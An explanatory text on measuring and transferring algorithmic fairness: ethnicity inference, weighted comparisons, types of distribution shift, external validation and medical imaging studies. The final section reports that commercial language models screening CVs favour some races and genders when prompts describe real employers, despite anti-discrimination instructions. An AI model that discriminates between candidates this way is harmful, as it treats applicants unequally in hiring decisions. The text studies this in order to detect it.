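Many lenders, employers and agencies have never asked people about their ethnicity or disability. The most accurate way to get this information is to ask a sample of those people. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers, for example, stated their own ethnicity and agreed to the use of their photos. But people who answer may differ from those who refuse. Suppose the model misses 20% of true cases among members of group B who answer and 40% among those who refuse. If half refuse, the measured false negative rate will be 20%, but the true rate will be 30%. Asking also creates a file of sensitive facts that could leak or influence later decisions.

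A cheaper method estimates each person's ethnicity from their surname and address, using census figures. Wrong guesses usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose group B supplies 10% of true cases, the model misses 30% of cases in B and 10% in A, and the guess is right for 80% of people in each group. Most of the people whom the method assigns to B then belong to A:

Truly B: 10% × 80% = 8% of all cases

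Truly A: 90% × 20% = 18% of all cases

Measured false negative rate in "B": (8 × 30% + 18 × 10%) / 26 = 16.2%

The measured rate in "A" is 10.5%, so a true gap of 20 points appears to be less than 6. Wrong guesses can also make a gap look larger than it is. If the model treats a district badly and the tester uses the same district to guess ethnicity, the guesses will be most accurate for the members of B whom the model treats worst. A small sample of self-reported ethnicity can show how often the guesses are wrong and help to correct the result. The privacy problem remains, because the tester assigns an ethnicity to people who never agreed to disclose one. The method is also of little use for disability, because testers can rarely infer it from names and addresses.

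A trusted third party, such as a statistics office or a university, can keep the group data away from the model's owner. The owner sends it identifiers, predictions and outcomes, and receives only totals for each group. People whose records don't match drop out of the test, which may disproportionately exclude migrants whose names have several spellings. Totals can also expose individuals. If a table shows one refusal among two disabled women over seventy, the woman who was accepted can work out that the other was refused. The third party has to suppress such small counts, which removes the results for the smallest groups.

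### Why error rates alone cannot settle fairness

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that unequal error rates do not prove that a model is unfair, even with perfect group records and a huge sample. Their argument concerns the best possible model, which predicts for each person the true chance of the outcome among people with the same inputs.

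Suppose such a model puts patients into two bands. In both groups, 80% of patients in the high band and 20% of those in the low band have a disease. The hospital treats everyone in the high band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the high band | 500 | 200 |
| Patients in the low band | 500 | 800 |
| True cases | 500 | 320 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

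The model gives every patient the correct risk, and adding group membership as an input would not improve its predictions. It still misses half the cases in B, because half of them are in the low band. To lower B's false negative rate to 20%, the hospital would have to treat 480 of B's low-band patients, 384 of whom are healthy, while refusing treatment to patients in A with the same inputs. The two groups' false negative rates would then match, but the hospital would be treating people with the same risk differently.

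Rates can also look equal because some patients are missing from the test data. Suppose a model finds 80% of all cases in group A, but in group B it finds 80% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. If people in group B with mild disease never reach the hospital, the measured rate is 80% for both groups. If half of group B's cases are mild, the true rate for group B is 60%.

Whether test results mislead in this way depends on how people were selected for the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depended only on the inputs or group membership, the best model for each group in the selected data still gives correct risks in the full population. If it depended only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but people with the same score have the same true risk in every group. If it depended on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, even that is not guaranteed. The tester cannot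 tell from the selected data which case applies, so they have to find out how people came to be included.

### Weighted comparisons

The remedy that Pfohl and colleagues propose is to add a comparison in which the groups are alike in some chosen respect. To examine group B, the tester takes all patients and weights each one by the share of patients with the same inputs who belong to B. This gives the whole population B's mix of inputs:

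High band: 700 patients × 200/700 = 200

Low band: 1,300 patients × 800/1,300 = 800

Weighted false negative rate: 160/320 = 50%

Remaining gap: 50% in B − 50% in the weighted population = 0

The different mix of inputs therefore explains the whole gap. If B's low-band patients had a 30% risk instead of 20%, B's false negative rate would be 60% and the weighted rate would be 56.7%. The 3.3-point difference would arise because patients with the same inputs have a different risk in B, so the model would lack information that group membership could supply.

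What the tester should hold equal depends on an assumption about why the groups differ.

| Assumption about the groups | What to hold equal |
|---|---|
| The mix of inputs differs, but the same inputs carry the same risk | The inputs |
| The disease is more common in one group, but looks the same in everyone who has it | The outcome |
| The same inputs carry different risks, or the disease looks different | Neither is enough alone |

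In the second row, a model that doesn't use group membership should satisfy equalized odds, so a clear gap in error rates means the assumption is wrong. In the third row, the tester can compare people with the same score, as in a test of calibration by group. All these assumptions are about causes, and the tester should state them so that doctors or other experts can challenge them.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census data, where nobody knows the true causes. Differences in inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They generally did not explain the variation when models predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved those predictions for nearly every group. A model's owner who saw only the performance gaps could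 not have told the two cases apart.

Weighting can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose developers had little data on a combination of inputs that is common in B, so the model misjudges everyone who has it. The weighted population contains many people with the same inputs, and the model fails them too, so no gap remains after weighting. Proxies cause a similar problem when the inputs almost reveal who belongs to B. The weighted population then consists mainly of B, and the tester is comparing the group largely with itself. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate poor fit from real differences between groups, and recommend using it alongside the ordinary comparison. They also assume that the label is sound and that accurate prediction for everyone is the right goal.

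Explaining why a model makes more errors for one group does not help the people it fails. The 160 people in B whose disease the model missed go untreated whatever the cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a US retailer whose staff confronted customers, and searched an 11-year-old girl, because of false matches. Regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. A weighted comparison might have traced those rates to poor photos or lighting, but that would not have changed the harm to the customers who were wrongly matched.

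An explained gap can still be avoidable, because the owner chose the inputs. Suppose the hospital adds a blood test that splits the low band in both groups into one-fifth of patients with an 80% risk and four-fifths with a 5% risk. If the hospital also treats the newly identified high-risk patients, the false negative rate falls from 20% to 4% in A and from 50% to 10% in B. The remaining gap in the weighted comparison is zero both before and after, but the ordinary gap shrinks from 30 points to 6.

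## Working out which changes in the data break fairness

A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another, or two years later, depending on what has changed and which definition of fairness the owner uses. Some changes break demographic parity but not equalized odds, while others do the reverse. The remedy also depends on the change. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) notes that developers can correct for a change in group sizes by weighting people according to their group. That correction does not work when the outcome itself has become more common or rarer.

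### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers define each kind of shift by what changes and what stays the same. A change in who is present alters the sizes of the groups but nothing within them:

P(group) changes; P(inputs, outcome | group) stays the same

A clinic that opens a branch beside a retirement home will treat more elderly patients, but they may be just like the elderly patients it already had. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%, the overall selection rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40%, although each group's own rate stays the same.

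A change in inputs, which researchers usually call covariate shift, alters the mix of people within a group:

P(inputs | group) changes; P(outcome | inputs, group) stays the same

If a lender starts advertising to students, more of its applicants will have low incomes and short credit histories, but an applicant with a given income and credit history will be as likely to repay as before.

A change in base rates, or label shift, makes the outcome more or less common in a group without changing what it looks like:

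P(outcome | group) changes; P(inputs | outcome, group) stays the same

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, suggest a new contraceptive pill as a possible cause, because it could make a disease more common in women but not in men. Their other example, new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better, is less clear-cut, because the typical case would also change if the new criteria counted milder cases.

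A change in how inputs relate to outcomes gives the same inputs a new meaning:

P(outcome | inputs, group) changes; P(inputs | group) stays the same

In a recession, people with the same incomes and credit histories as last year's applicants may default more often. In medicine, a disease can stay equally common but start to cause different symptoms. When the symptoms differ in this way between groups, Pfohl and colleagues call it "presentation shift".

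These changes can look alike in the data. When a disease becomes rarer, fewer people have its symptoms, and those who do are less likely to have the disease. A change in base rates therefore alters both the mix of inputs and the risk associated with each input. A tester who sees only that the inputs have changed cannot tell which kind of shift has happened, and has to find out what stayed the same.

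Several changes often happen together. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, call this a compound shift and give the example of a new imaging device. Its pictures look different, and if some groups get access to it more easily than others, the mix of patients and illnesses changes too. A change in doctors' habits can have a similar effect. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) covers changes in what clinicians record and when. For example, if doctors who used to order a blood test for everyone start ordering it only for patients who look ill, the records change, and so does the meaning of a missing test, even if the patients are the same.

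### Which fairness results carry over

A model applies a fixed rule to its inputs, so each fairness measure depends on only part of the data. Schrouff and colleagues list conditions under which three measures carry over to a new setting:

Accuracy for people with the same inputs: P(outcome | inputs) is the same in both settings

Demographic parity gap: P(inputs | group) is the same in both settings

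Equalized odds gap: P(inputs | outcome, group) is the same in both settings

The second condition works because a group's selection rate depends only on how common each combination of inputs is in that group. The third condition applies the same reasoning separately to people who have the outcome and people who don't. The first condition is weaker than it looks, because it protects accuracy for each combination of inputs but not average accuracy, which still falls if more people have inputs for which the model is less accurate.

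For a model to stay calibrated within each group when the data changes, P(outcome | inputs, group) must stay the same, and every score must already have been correct for the person's inputs and group. Suppose a model gives a score of 30% to equal numbers of people with a 20% risk and people with a 40% risk. The score is calibrated, but if the higher-risk people later make up three-quarters of those who get it, 35% of everyone with that score will have the outcome.

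| What changes | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is present | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Inputs | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if every score was correct |
| Base rates | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
| How inputs relate to outcomes | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Several at once | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

Demographic parity still holds after a change in how inputs relate to outcomes only because it does not measure outcomes. A lender's model could approve the same share of each group throughout a recession even as more and more of the people it approved in one group could not repay their loans.

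The first row of the table applies only if the groups whose sizes changed are the ones that the tester compares. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, show how a hidden factor can break equalized odds. Suppose a model has no fairness gap on images from new scanners but a 20-point gap on images from old ones, and both groups use the scanners in the same proportions:

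First hospital, 90% new scanners: 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 20 = 2 points

Second hospital, 10% new scanners: 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 20 = 18 points

A model with no gap between groups on either scanner would have none at the second hospital, unless one group gets worse equipment. Suppose the model misses 10% of cases on new scanners and 40% on old ones, in both groups. A group with 10% of its scans on old machines then has a false negative rate of 13%, while a group with 90% of its scans on old machines has a rate of 37%. If the second hospital uses a scanner that was absent from the development data, nobody can calculate the hospital's gap, because the gap on that scanner is unknown. An and colleagues found such cases harder to handle than changes in proportions.

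### When one group's base rate falls

Suppose a model screens two groups, A and B, for a disease that 30% of each group has. In both groups, it finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease. A vaccination campaign then reaches only group B and cuts its disease rate to 10%. People who still get the disease have the same symptoms as before.

Selection rate in B, before: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 10% = 24% + 7% = 31%

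Selection rate in B, after: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 8% + 9% = 17%

True cases among the flagged, before: 24 / 31 = 77%

True cases among the flagged, after: 8 / 17 = 47%

The error rates in B are still 20% and 10%, so equalized odds still holds. Demographic parity does not, because the model flags 31% of A and 17% of B. Flags are also wrong more often in B. If flagged people go on to have a biopsy, more than half of the people biopsied in B are now not ill, compared with 23% in A.

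The problem does not show up in average accuracy, which rises in B from 87% to 89%. This is because the model is right about 90% of healthy people and 80% of ill people, and B now has a larger share of healthy people.

Whether the model has become unfair depends on how people use it. A healthy person's risk of an unnecessary biopsy is still 10% in both groups. A doctor would also want the lower selection rate in B, since fewer people there are ill. But a doctor who still reads every flag as a 77% chance of disease will overestimate the risk for flagged patients in B and may treat some of them needlessly.

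### The 2026 result on base rates

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that this pattern is general. If P(inputs | outcome, group) stays the same, each group's score distributions for ill people and for healthy people also stay the same. Both error rates at any given threshold are therefore unchanged, however much the base rates change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, had already noted that equalized odds still holds after such a shift.

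Asiaee and Aryan also proved that demographic parity almost never does. Let D be the share of true cases that the model flags in a group minus the share of other people that it flags there. A model that satisfied demographic parity before the shift still satisfies it afterwards only if:

change in A's base rate × D in A = change in B's base rate × D in B

In the example, D is 70 points in both groups, so parity would still hold only if both base rates changed by the same number of points. When only B's base rate changes, parity can still hold only if D is zero in B, which means the model flags ill and healthy people in B equally often.

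For owners who have to keep selection rates equal, perhaps because of a legal requirement, Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that needs no outcomes from the new population. The owner first estimates each group's new base rate. One way is to work backwards from the new selection rate and the old error rates:

(17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 10%

The owner then adjusts the scores. The odds of disease in B were 3 to 7 and are now 1 to 9, so the owner multiplies the odds behind every score in B by 7/27. A score of 77%, or odds of 24 to 7, becomes odds of 24 to 27, or 47%, which matches the true share above. Finally, the owner sets a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same selection rate, and chooses the rate with the lowest estimated error.

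Asiaee and Aryan tested the correction on artificial data in which one group's base rate rose from 30% to 50% and the other's fell from 50% to 30%. The equalized odds gap in the table is the sum of the gaps in the two error rates.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 10.6 points | 2.9 points |
| New thresholds only | 81.0% | 2.3 points | 14.9 points |
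| Full correction | 81.0% | 2.0 points | 15.2 points |

Nearly all the improvement in parity came from the new thresholds. The adjusted scores are useful mainly because they are correct for the new population, which also lets the owner estimate accuracy before outcomes are known. Restoring parity made the equalized odds gap about five times as large. Some error is unavoidable under demographic parity when base rates differ, because the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, as Parikh and colleagues explain. With base rates of 30% and 10%, the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

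The correction assumes that the owner knows everyone's group, that the original scores were calibrated and, most importantly, that the disease still looks the same in the data. Suppose B's base rate is still 30%, but its selection rate has fallen to 17% because a new records system leaves out some symptoms. The model now finds only a third of B's true cases (0.30 × 33% + 0.70 × 10% = 17%). The formula would still give a base rate of 10%, so the owner would lower B's scores even though the model was already missing most of B's cases. Inputs and selection rates alone may not show whether the base rate fell or the records changed, so the owner needs some confirmed outcomes from the new population.

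Asiaee and Aryan tested the correction on artificial data and on census income data, but they created the shift themselves and kept the assumption true. The results therefore show that the correction works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds. Using separate thresholds also treats people differently because of their group, which raises the legal objection to using a protected attribute in decisions.

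### A test for what has changed

Schrouff and colleagues designed a test to identify which parts of the data differ between two sites. The tester first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the graph for a model that identifies skin conditions from photos, age and sex affect both the condition and the photo, and the condition affects the photo. The tester then checks whether the site affects each variable directly or only through that variable's causes.

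Suppose 5% of young patients and 20% of old patients have a disease at each of two hospitals. The first hospital's patients are 80% young and the second's are 20% young, so the overall disease rates are 8% and 17%. To remove the effect of age, the tester weights the patients so that young and old count equally at each hospital. Both rates become 12.5%, so age explains the whole difference. If 30% of old patients at the second hospital had the disease instead, its weighted rate would be 17.5%, and the tester would conclude that something about the site affects the disease rate.

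When there are many causes, the tester trains a classifier to predict a patient's site from them and calculates the weights from its outputs. The tester compares the weighted averages at the two sites with a significance test, and repeats the procedure on many random resamples of the data. Photos are too complex to average, so the tester summarises each one by a model's predictions from it, which can hide differences that don't affect those predictions.

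To check the method, the researchers compared random parts of the US data with each other and got false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. They then removed some younger acne patients from one part. The test correctly detected changes in age and in the frequency of acne, and found no change in the photos.

### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

The researchers applied the test to a skin-condition model trained on 12,024 adult cases from 17 US sites. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions.

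| Age | Accuracy, United States | Accuracy, Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |
| Largest gap | 1.05 points | 12.86 points |

A developer with only the US results could reasonably have called the model fair to all ages. The overall Colombian accuracy of 79.4% also understates the problem, because it includes 544 children, for whom the model was more accurate than for any adult group. Accuracy for adults alone was about 77%.

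The test showed that everything in the graph had changed. Colombian patients were older, three conditions were more or less common than age and sex would explain, and the photos differed too, so none of the conditions for carrying fairness over held. The change in age mix cannot explain the results in the table, since it would not alter accuracy within an age group. Differences in how common the conditions were cannot explain all of the results either, because even for a single common skin growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, although these comparisons rest on few patients.

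The gap was even larger, at about 21 points, in data from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Adding those data to the training set left the age gap in correct first guesses in Colombia at about 11 points. The extra cases made the training data larger and more varied, but not more like the Colombian data in the ways that mattered for fairness.

### Intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues also trained a model on records from a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012 to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients from general units, then tested it on held-out patients from those units and on 10,442 patients from two heart units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with low accuracy in the general units and among those with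 high accuracy in the heart units.

The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but the gap in the heart units grew to 11.4. A hospital that adjusted the model using data from its general units would have made it less fair for heart patients.

The test detected differences between the units in patients' age, sex, previous illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the reason for admission, which the model did not receive, explained most of these differences.

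Both models are now old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to current systems. The reasoning behind the test still applies, but the test relies on an assumed causal graph and cannot examine causes that nobody recorded. With few patients, it can miss real changes, so a clean result does not prove that nothing has changed. It also needs outcomes from the new site. Anyone who has those can measure the fairness gap directly, but the test can help explain the gap and choose a remedy.

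### Later diagnostic methods

Schrouff's test shows which parts of the data have changed, but not how much each change affects the model. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides the total change in performance among its causes. The effect of one change can depend on which others have already happened, so the method averages over all possible orders. A change that doesn't affect performance gets a share of zero. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that outline structures in medical images. For example, it can estimate what would happen if experts changed their rules for drawing the outlines but the scanners stayed the same.

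A simpler calculation separates the effect of new inputs from the effect of a new relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose 20% of cases at one hospital are complex, and a model gets 10% of simple cases and 30% of complex cases wrong there. At another hospital, 50% of cases are complex, and the model gets 10% of simple cases and 40% of complex cases wrong.

First hospital: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 30% = 14%

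First hospital's error rates, second hospital's mix: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 30% = 20%

Second hospital: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 40% = 25%

The new mix of cases adds 6 points of error, and the new relation adds 5. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) starts with this kind of split, then divides each part among individual variables.

A small fall in average accuracy can still hide a large fall for some people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose accuracy is 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. That 2-point fall could come from a 20-point drop among a tenth of the patients. The paper's method first tests whether accuracy has fallen too far in any subgroup because of a change in either the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes. An expert decides in advance how small a subgroup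 to consider and how large a fall to tolerate. If the test finds a problem, a second stage looks for a few variables that could explain it.

Unlike many earlier methods, this one doesn't need a detailed causal graph, and it can find affected subgroups that nobody specified in advance. But the second stage keeps every explanation that the data don't rule out, so many will remain when there is little data. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to choose among them.

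Other methods suit particular fairness measures. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates the effect of base rates from differences in how well a model works for two groups of patients. In a public sample of intensive-care data, the effect of base rates was large. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction, which is useful for demographic parity. If a welfare model's average risk score rises, the method can distinguish an increase in single parents from an increase in unemployment among single parents. Because it doesn't require outcomes, a team could use it while monitoring a model whose outcomes take years to appear.

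### Limits on how far a gap can grow

Before using a model somewhere new, an owner may want to know how bad the fairness gap could get. Chen and colleagues derived upper limits for this. For two groups whose base rates change, with D defined as before and M for the largest change in a group's base rate:

new demographic parity gap ≤ old gap + (M in A × D in A) + (M in B × D in B)

In the screening example, the old gap is zero and only B's base rate changes, by 20 points. The limit is 0.20 × 0.70 = 14 points, which equals the gap that appeared (31% − 17%). If both base rates could move by up to 20 points, the limit would be 28 points. The gap would reach that limit if A's base rate rose to 50% and B's fell to 10%, but would stay at zero if both fell by 20 points.

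The limit is higher for models that better distinguish ill people from healthy ones, because their D is larger. A model that flagged people at random would have a D of zero, so no change in base rates could affect its selection rates.

Chen and colleagues give a similar limit for a change in inputs:

new demographic parity gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of √[s(1 − s) × V]

Here s is the group's selection rate, and V measures how much the mix of inputs has changed. To calculate V, the owner divides each input combination's new frequency by its old one, and takes the variance of these ratios over the old population. Suppose half of group B has some symptom, and that share rises to 60%. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so V is 0.04. With a selection rate of 31%, the gap could grow by up to 9 points.

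These limits are only as accurate as the estimate of the size of the shift. An owner with inputs from the new population can estimate V without waiting for outcomes. Future base rates are harder to estimate, because the development data don't show how far a disease will spread or how many borrowers will lose their jobs. Past changes offer some guidance, but not for an unprecedented event. If the owner assumes nothing about base rates, the screening model could flag from 10% to 80% of a group, and the gap could be as large as 70 points.

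Group sizes are an exception, since the most extreme mix is a population made up entirely of one group. Taturyan and colleagues use this to give guarantees for every possible mix, but they have to assume that nothing changes within the groups.

Chen and colleagues compared their limits with real changes in US census data from 2014 to 2018, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. When they moved a model from one year to another in the same state, base rates changed more than inputs. The limit overestimated the growth in the demographic parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. When they moved a model between states, inputs changed more, and the limit was useful only at some decision thresholds.

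When inputs and base rates both change, an owner cannot add the two limits, because the effect of the second change depends on how the first changed the population. The formulas therefore give no usable limit for a case like the skin-condition model in Colombia, where patients, conditions and photos all changed at once.

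## Testing the model on people and settings it has not seen

A model's owner rarely knows enough about a new population to predict how a fairness gap will change. It is more direct to run the model on data from another place or time and count its errors in each group. Researchers call this external validation, and they seldom use it to check fairness. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven studies compared groups of mothers, and five of them found accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. None had set a fairness threshold in advance.

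### Building the test

If the claim is that a model works in new hospitals or regions, for example, the test should hold out whole hospitals or regions. For a claim about next year, the developer trains on cases up to some date and tests on later ones. A random split would put cases from the later period in the training data, so the model would learn from the period it is supposed to predict.

A developer with data from five hospitals can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test set once. The developer should report the results for each hospital separately, because a gap that favours group A at one hospital and group B at another can average out to zero.

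The number of sites also limits what the test can show. Suppose a buyer tests a finished model at five hospitals, and the sixth comes at random from the same pool. The chance that the sixth turns out worse than all the others is one in six:

chance that the next site is the worst so far = 1 / (number of sites tested + 1)

Getting this down to 5% takes 19 sites, however many patients each one supplies.

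Data from held-out sites still reflects the developer's habits, such as discarding blurred images or incomplete records. A stronger test adds data that someone else collected, ideally the buyer, who withholds the labels from the developer. The test should also match the conditions of use, including poor scans, half-filled forms, the real prompt and the threshold that staff will apply. A developer who changes the model after seeing the results needs fresh data for the next test.

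The buyer should set the pass mark before anyone runs the model, including the lowest acceptable accuracy and the largest acceptable gap between groups at each site. The pass mark also determines how many cases the test needs. Suppose the buyer requires the whole confidence interval for the gap in false negative rates to stay below 10 points. If the model misses 10% of true cases in group A and 13% in group B, the gap is 3 points, so the margin of error can be at most 7 points. The test then needs about 160 true cases from each group at every site.

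Poor results at a new hospital can mean that its patients differ from those in the development data or that the model does worse on similar patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates these explanations by also measuring performance on the outside patients who resemble the development patients. When four of the hospitals in its experiment served as the outside site, the ordinary comparison showed a gap between internal and external performance, and matching the patients could change the conclusion.

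Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% at a new hospital but is 89% among patients there who match those in the original data. Nearly all of the fall then comes from unfamiliar kinds of patient, and the developer needs more data on them. If accuracy is 80% among the matched patients too, something else has changed, perhaps the scanner or the way doctors record diagnoses. In both cases the model is 80% accurate for the hospital's patients overall.

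### The chest X-ray study

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested on a large scale whether fairness carries over to other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston:

4 findings × 4 attributes × 6 training methods × 12 settings × 3 random seeds = 3,456

The findings were fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, and "no finding", which means a healthy X-ray. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The researchers trained models in the ordinary way and with five methods intended to reduce reliance on shortcuts, make models fairer or help them work on new data. They tested the models on five outside datasets from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam.

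They compared groups on the error that leaves an ill patient untreated. For the three diseases, this error is a false negative. For "no finding", it is a false positive, because the model has labeled an ill patient healthy.

In Boston, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40 was 20 points, and some of the special methods closed it with little loss of overall performance. A developer who tested no further could have reported a fair and accurate model. However, even in Boston, models for "no finding" with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

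The researchers next pooled the outside datasets and checked whether the better models in Boston were also better elsewhere. The models with better overall performance in Boston also performed better elsewhere in all 16 combinations of finding and attribute. Whether the fairer models were also fairer elsewhere depended on the combination. In eight combinations, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was at least 0.5, and it was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age. In three, the correlation was positive but weak. In the other five, including a collapsed lung by sex and race at −0.50, it was negative, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

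The negative correlation means that in those five combinations, a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would probably have picked one of the less fair models for everyone else. It does not mean that every model became less fair, because it only describes how the models ranked against each other.

Pooling the datasets makes some of these results hard to interpret. Patients aged 80 to 100 make up 22.6% of the Spanish dataset but only 0.9% of each Maryland dataset, so an age gap in the pooled data may partly reflect differences between hospitals. The study's evidence on racial gaps outside Boston is also limited, because only the Californian dataset, which comes from one hospital system, recorded race.

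### Splitting the new gap

Yang and colleagues also split the gap at a new hospital into parts. The preprint of their study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), sets out the formula, which amounts to:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

For example, they trained a model on the Californian data to recognise healthy X-rays. In California, it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 points. When they tested it in Boston, that error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. The model therefore underdiagnosed women more often in Boston, by 3.2 points, and nearly all of that gap (3.1 points) arose because the error rate increased more for women than for men.

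If the rate had risen by 3.9 points for both sexes, the model would have become worse without becoming less fair. The gap can also close because the move raises the error rate more for the group that the model used to serve better. A tester should therefore report both groups' error rates at both hospitals as well as the gap.

When the researchers repeated the split for other findings and attributes, the unequal effect of the move was always a significant part of the new gap. They conclude that developers should work on this effect as well as on the gap in the original setting. The formula is only arithmetic and cannot explain why women fared worse in Boston, but developers can use it to decide whose X-rays to examine first.

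### Choosing a model before the new data arrive

Developers often have to choose a model before they have any data from the places that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only Boston data, after dropping models whose overall performance was clearly below that of the best ordinary model. They tested each rule on 42 combinations of outside dataset, finding and attribute, measuring how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest gap among all the models for that combination.

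Rules that picked the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps at hospitals elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers measured this information by how well the group could be predicted from the features (attribute recovery). A plausible reason is that a model with little information about age cannot use age as a shortcut, and the link between age and disease differs between hospitals.

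The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce a p-value that small, so the researchers apparently compared 1,000 random resamples for each rule. The 42 combinations also share the same five datasets, so they are not independent. The finding is a reasonable guide to similar X-ray models, but it is far from certain.

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues challenged the idea behind the rule. If a model's features contain no information about group membership, the model must satisfy demographic parity, so its error rates will usually differ between groups with different base rates. On a standard Dutch dataset, removing almost all information about group membership raised the equalized odds gap from 5 to 31 points.

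Their own X-ray results supported the rule more. They used the Californian X-rays and removed half of the women with the disease, so that the disease rate differed by sex. A classifier could predict a patient's sex from an ordinary model's features with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model for fluid in the lungs | Score for recovering sex | Equalized odds gap | Gap in calibration bias |
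|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Information about sex reduced overall | 0.62 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Information about sex reduced separately among ill and healthy patients | 0.60 | 2 points | 7 points |

Reducing the information halved the equalized odds gap, and reducing it separately among ill and healthy patients worked even better, but both approaches worsened calibration. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods removed only part of the information. That would fit Yang's results, which show that having less of the information was better, but not that removing all of it would be best. The dispute remains open because Parikh and colleagues did not test their X-ray models at another hospital.

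Other recent work also suggests that accuracy transfers more easily than fairness. *FairGen* (2026) presents a method for creating artificial medical images to make models fairer. On three outside collections, accuracy remained competitive with that of other methods, but the fairness results were mixed and depended on the measure.

Yang measured the eight rules against a choice made using labelled cases from the new site. A hospital that has such cases can make that choice itself, so it does not need a rule based on data from Boston.

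### Language models that screen CVs

A longer prompt can be an unfamiliar setting for a language model. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested developed gaps of up to 12 points between groups when the prompt described a real employer, even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. An employer who tested such an instruction on short prompts and saw no bias would have been wrong to rely on it.

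The gap depended on details that should not have mattered. With three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the results by race were:

| Prompt | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Short, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| With Meta's description of its culture, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| With the same description, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
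| The same, but accepting only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returned |

A tester who stopped at the third row would have concluded that asking for reasons solves the problem.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity statements on Meta's careers page explained why the gaps always favoured Black candidates and women. But when they deleted these statements, the gaps stayed about the same. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. The cause is still unknown.

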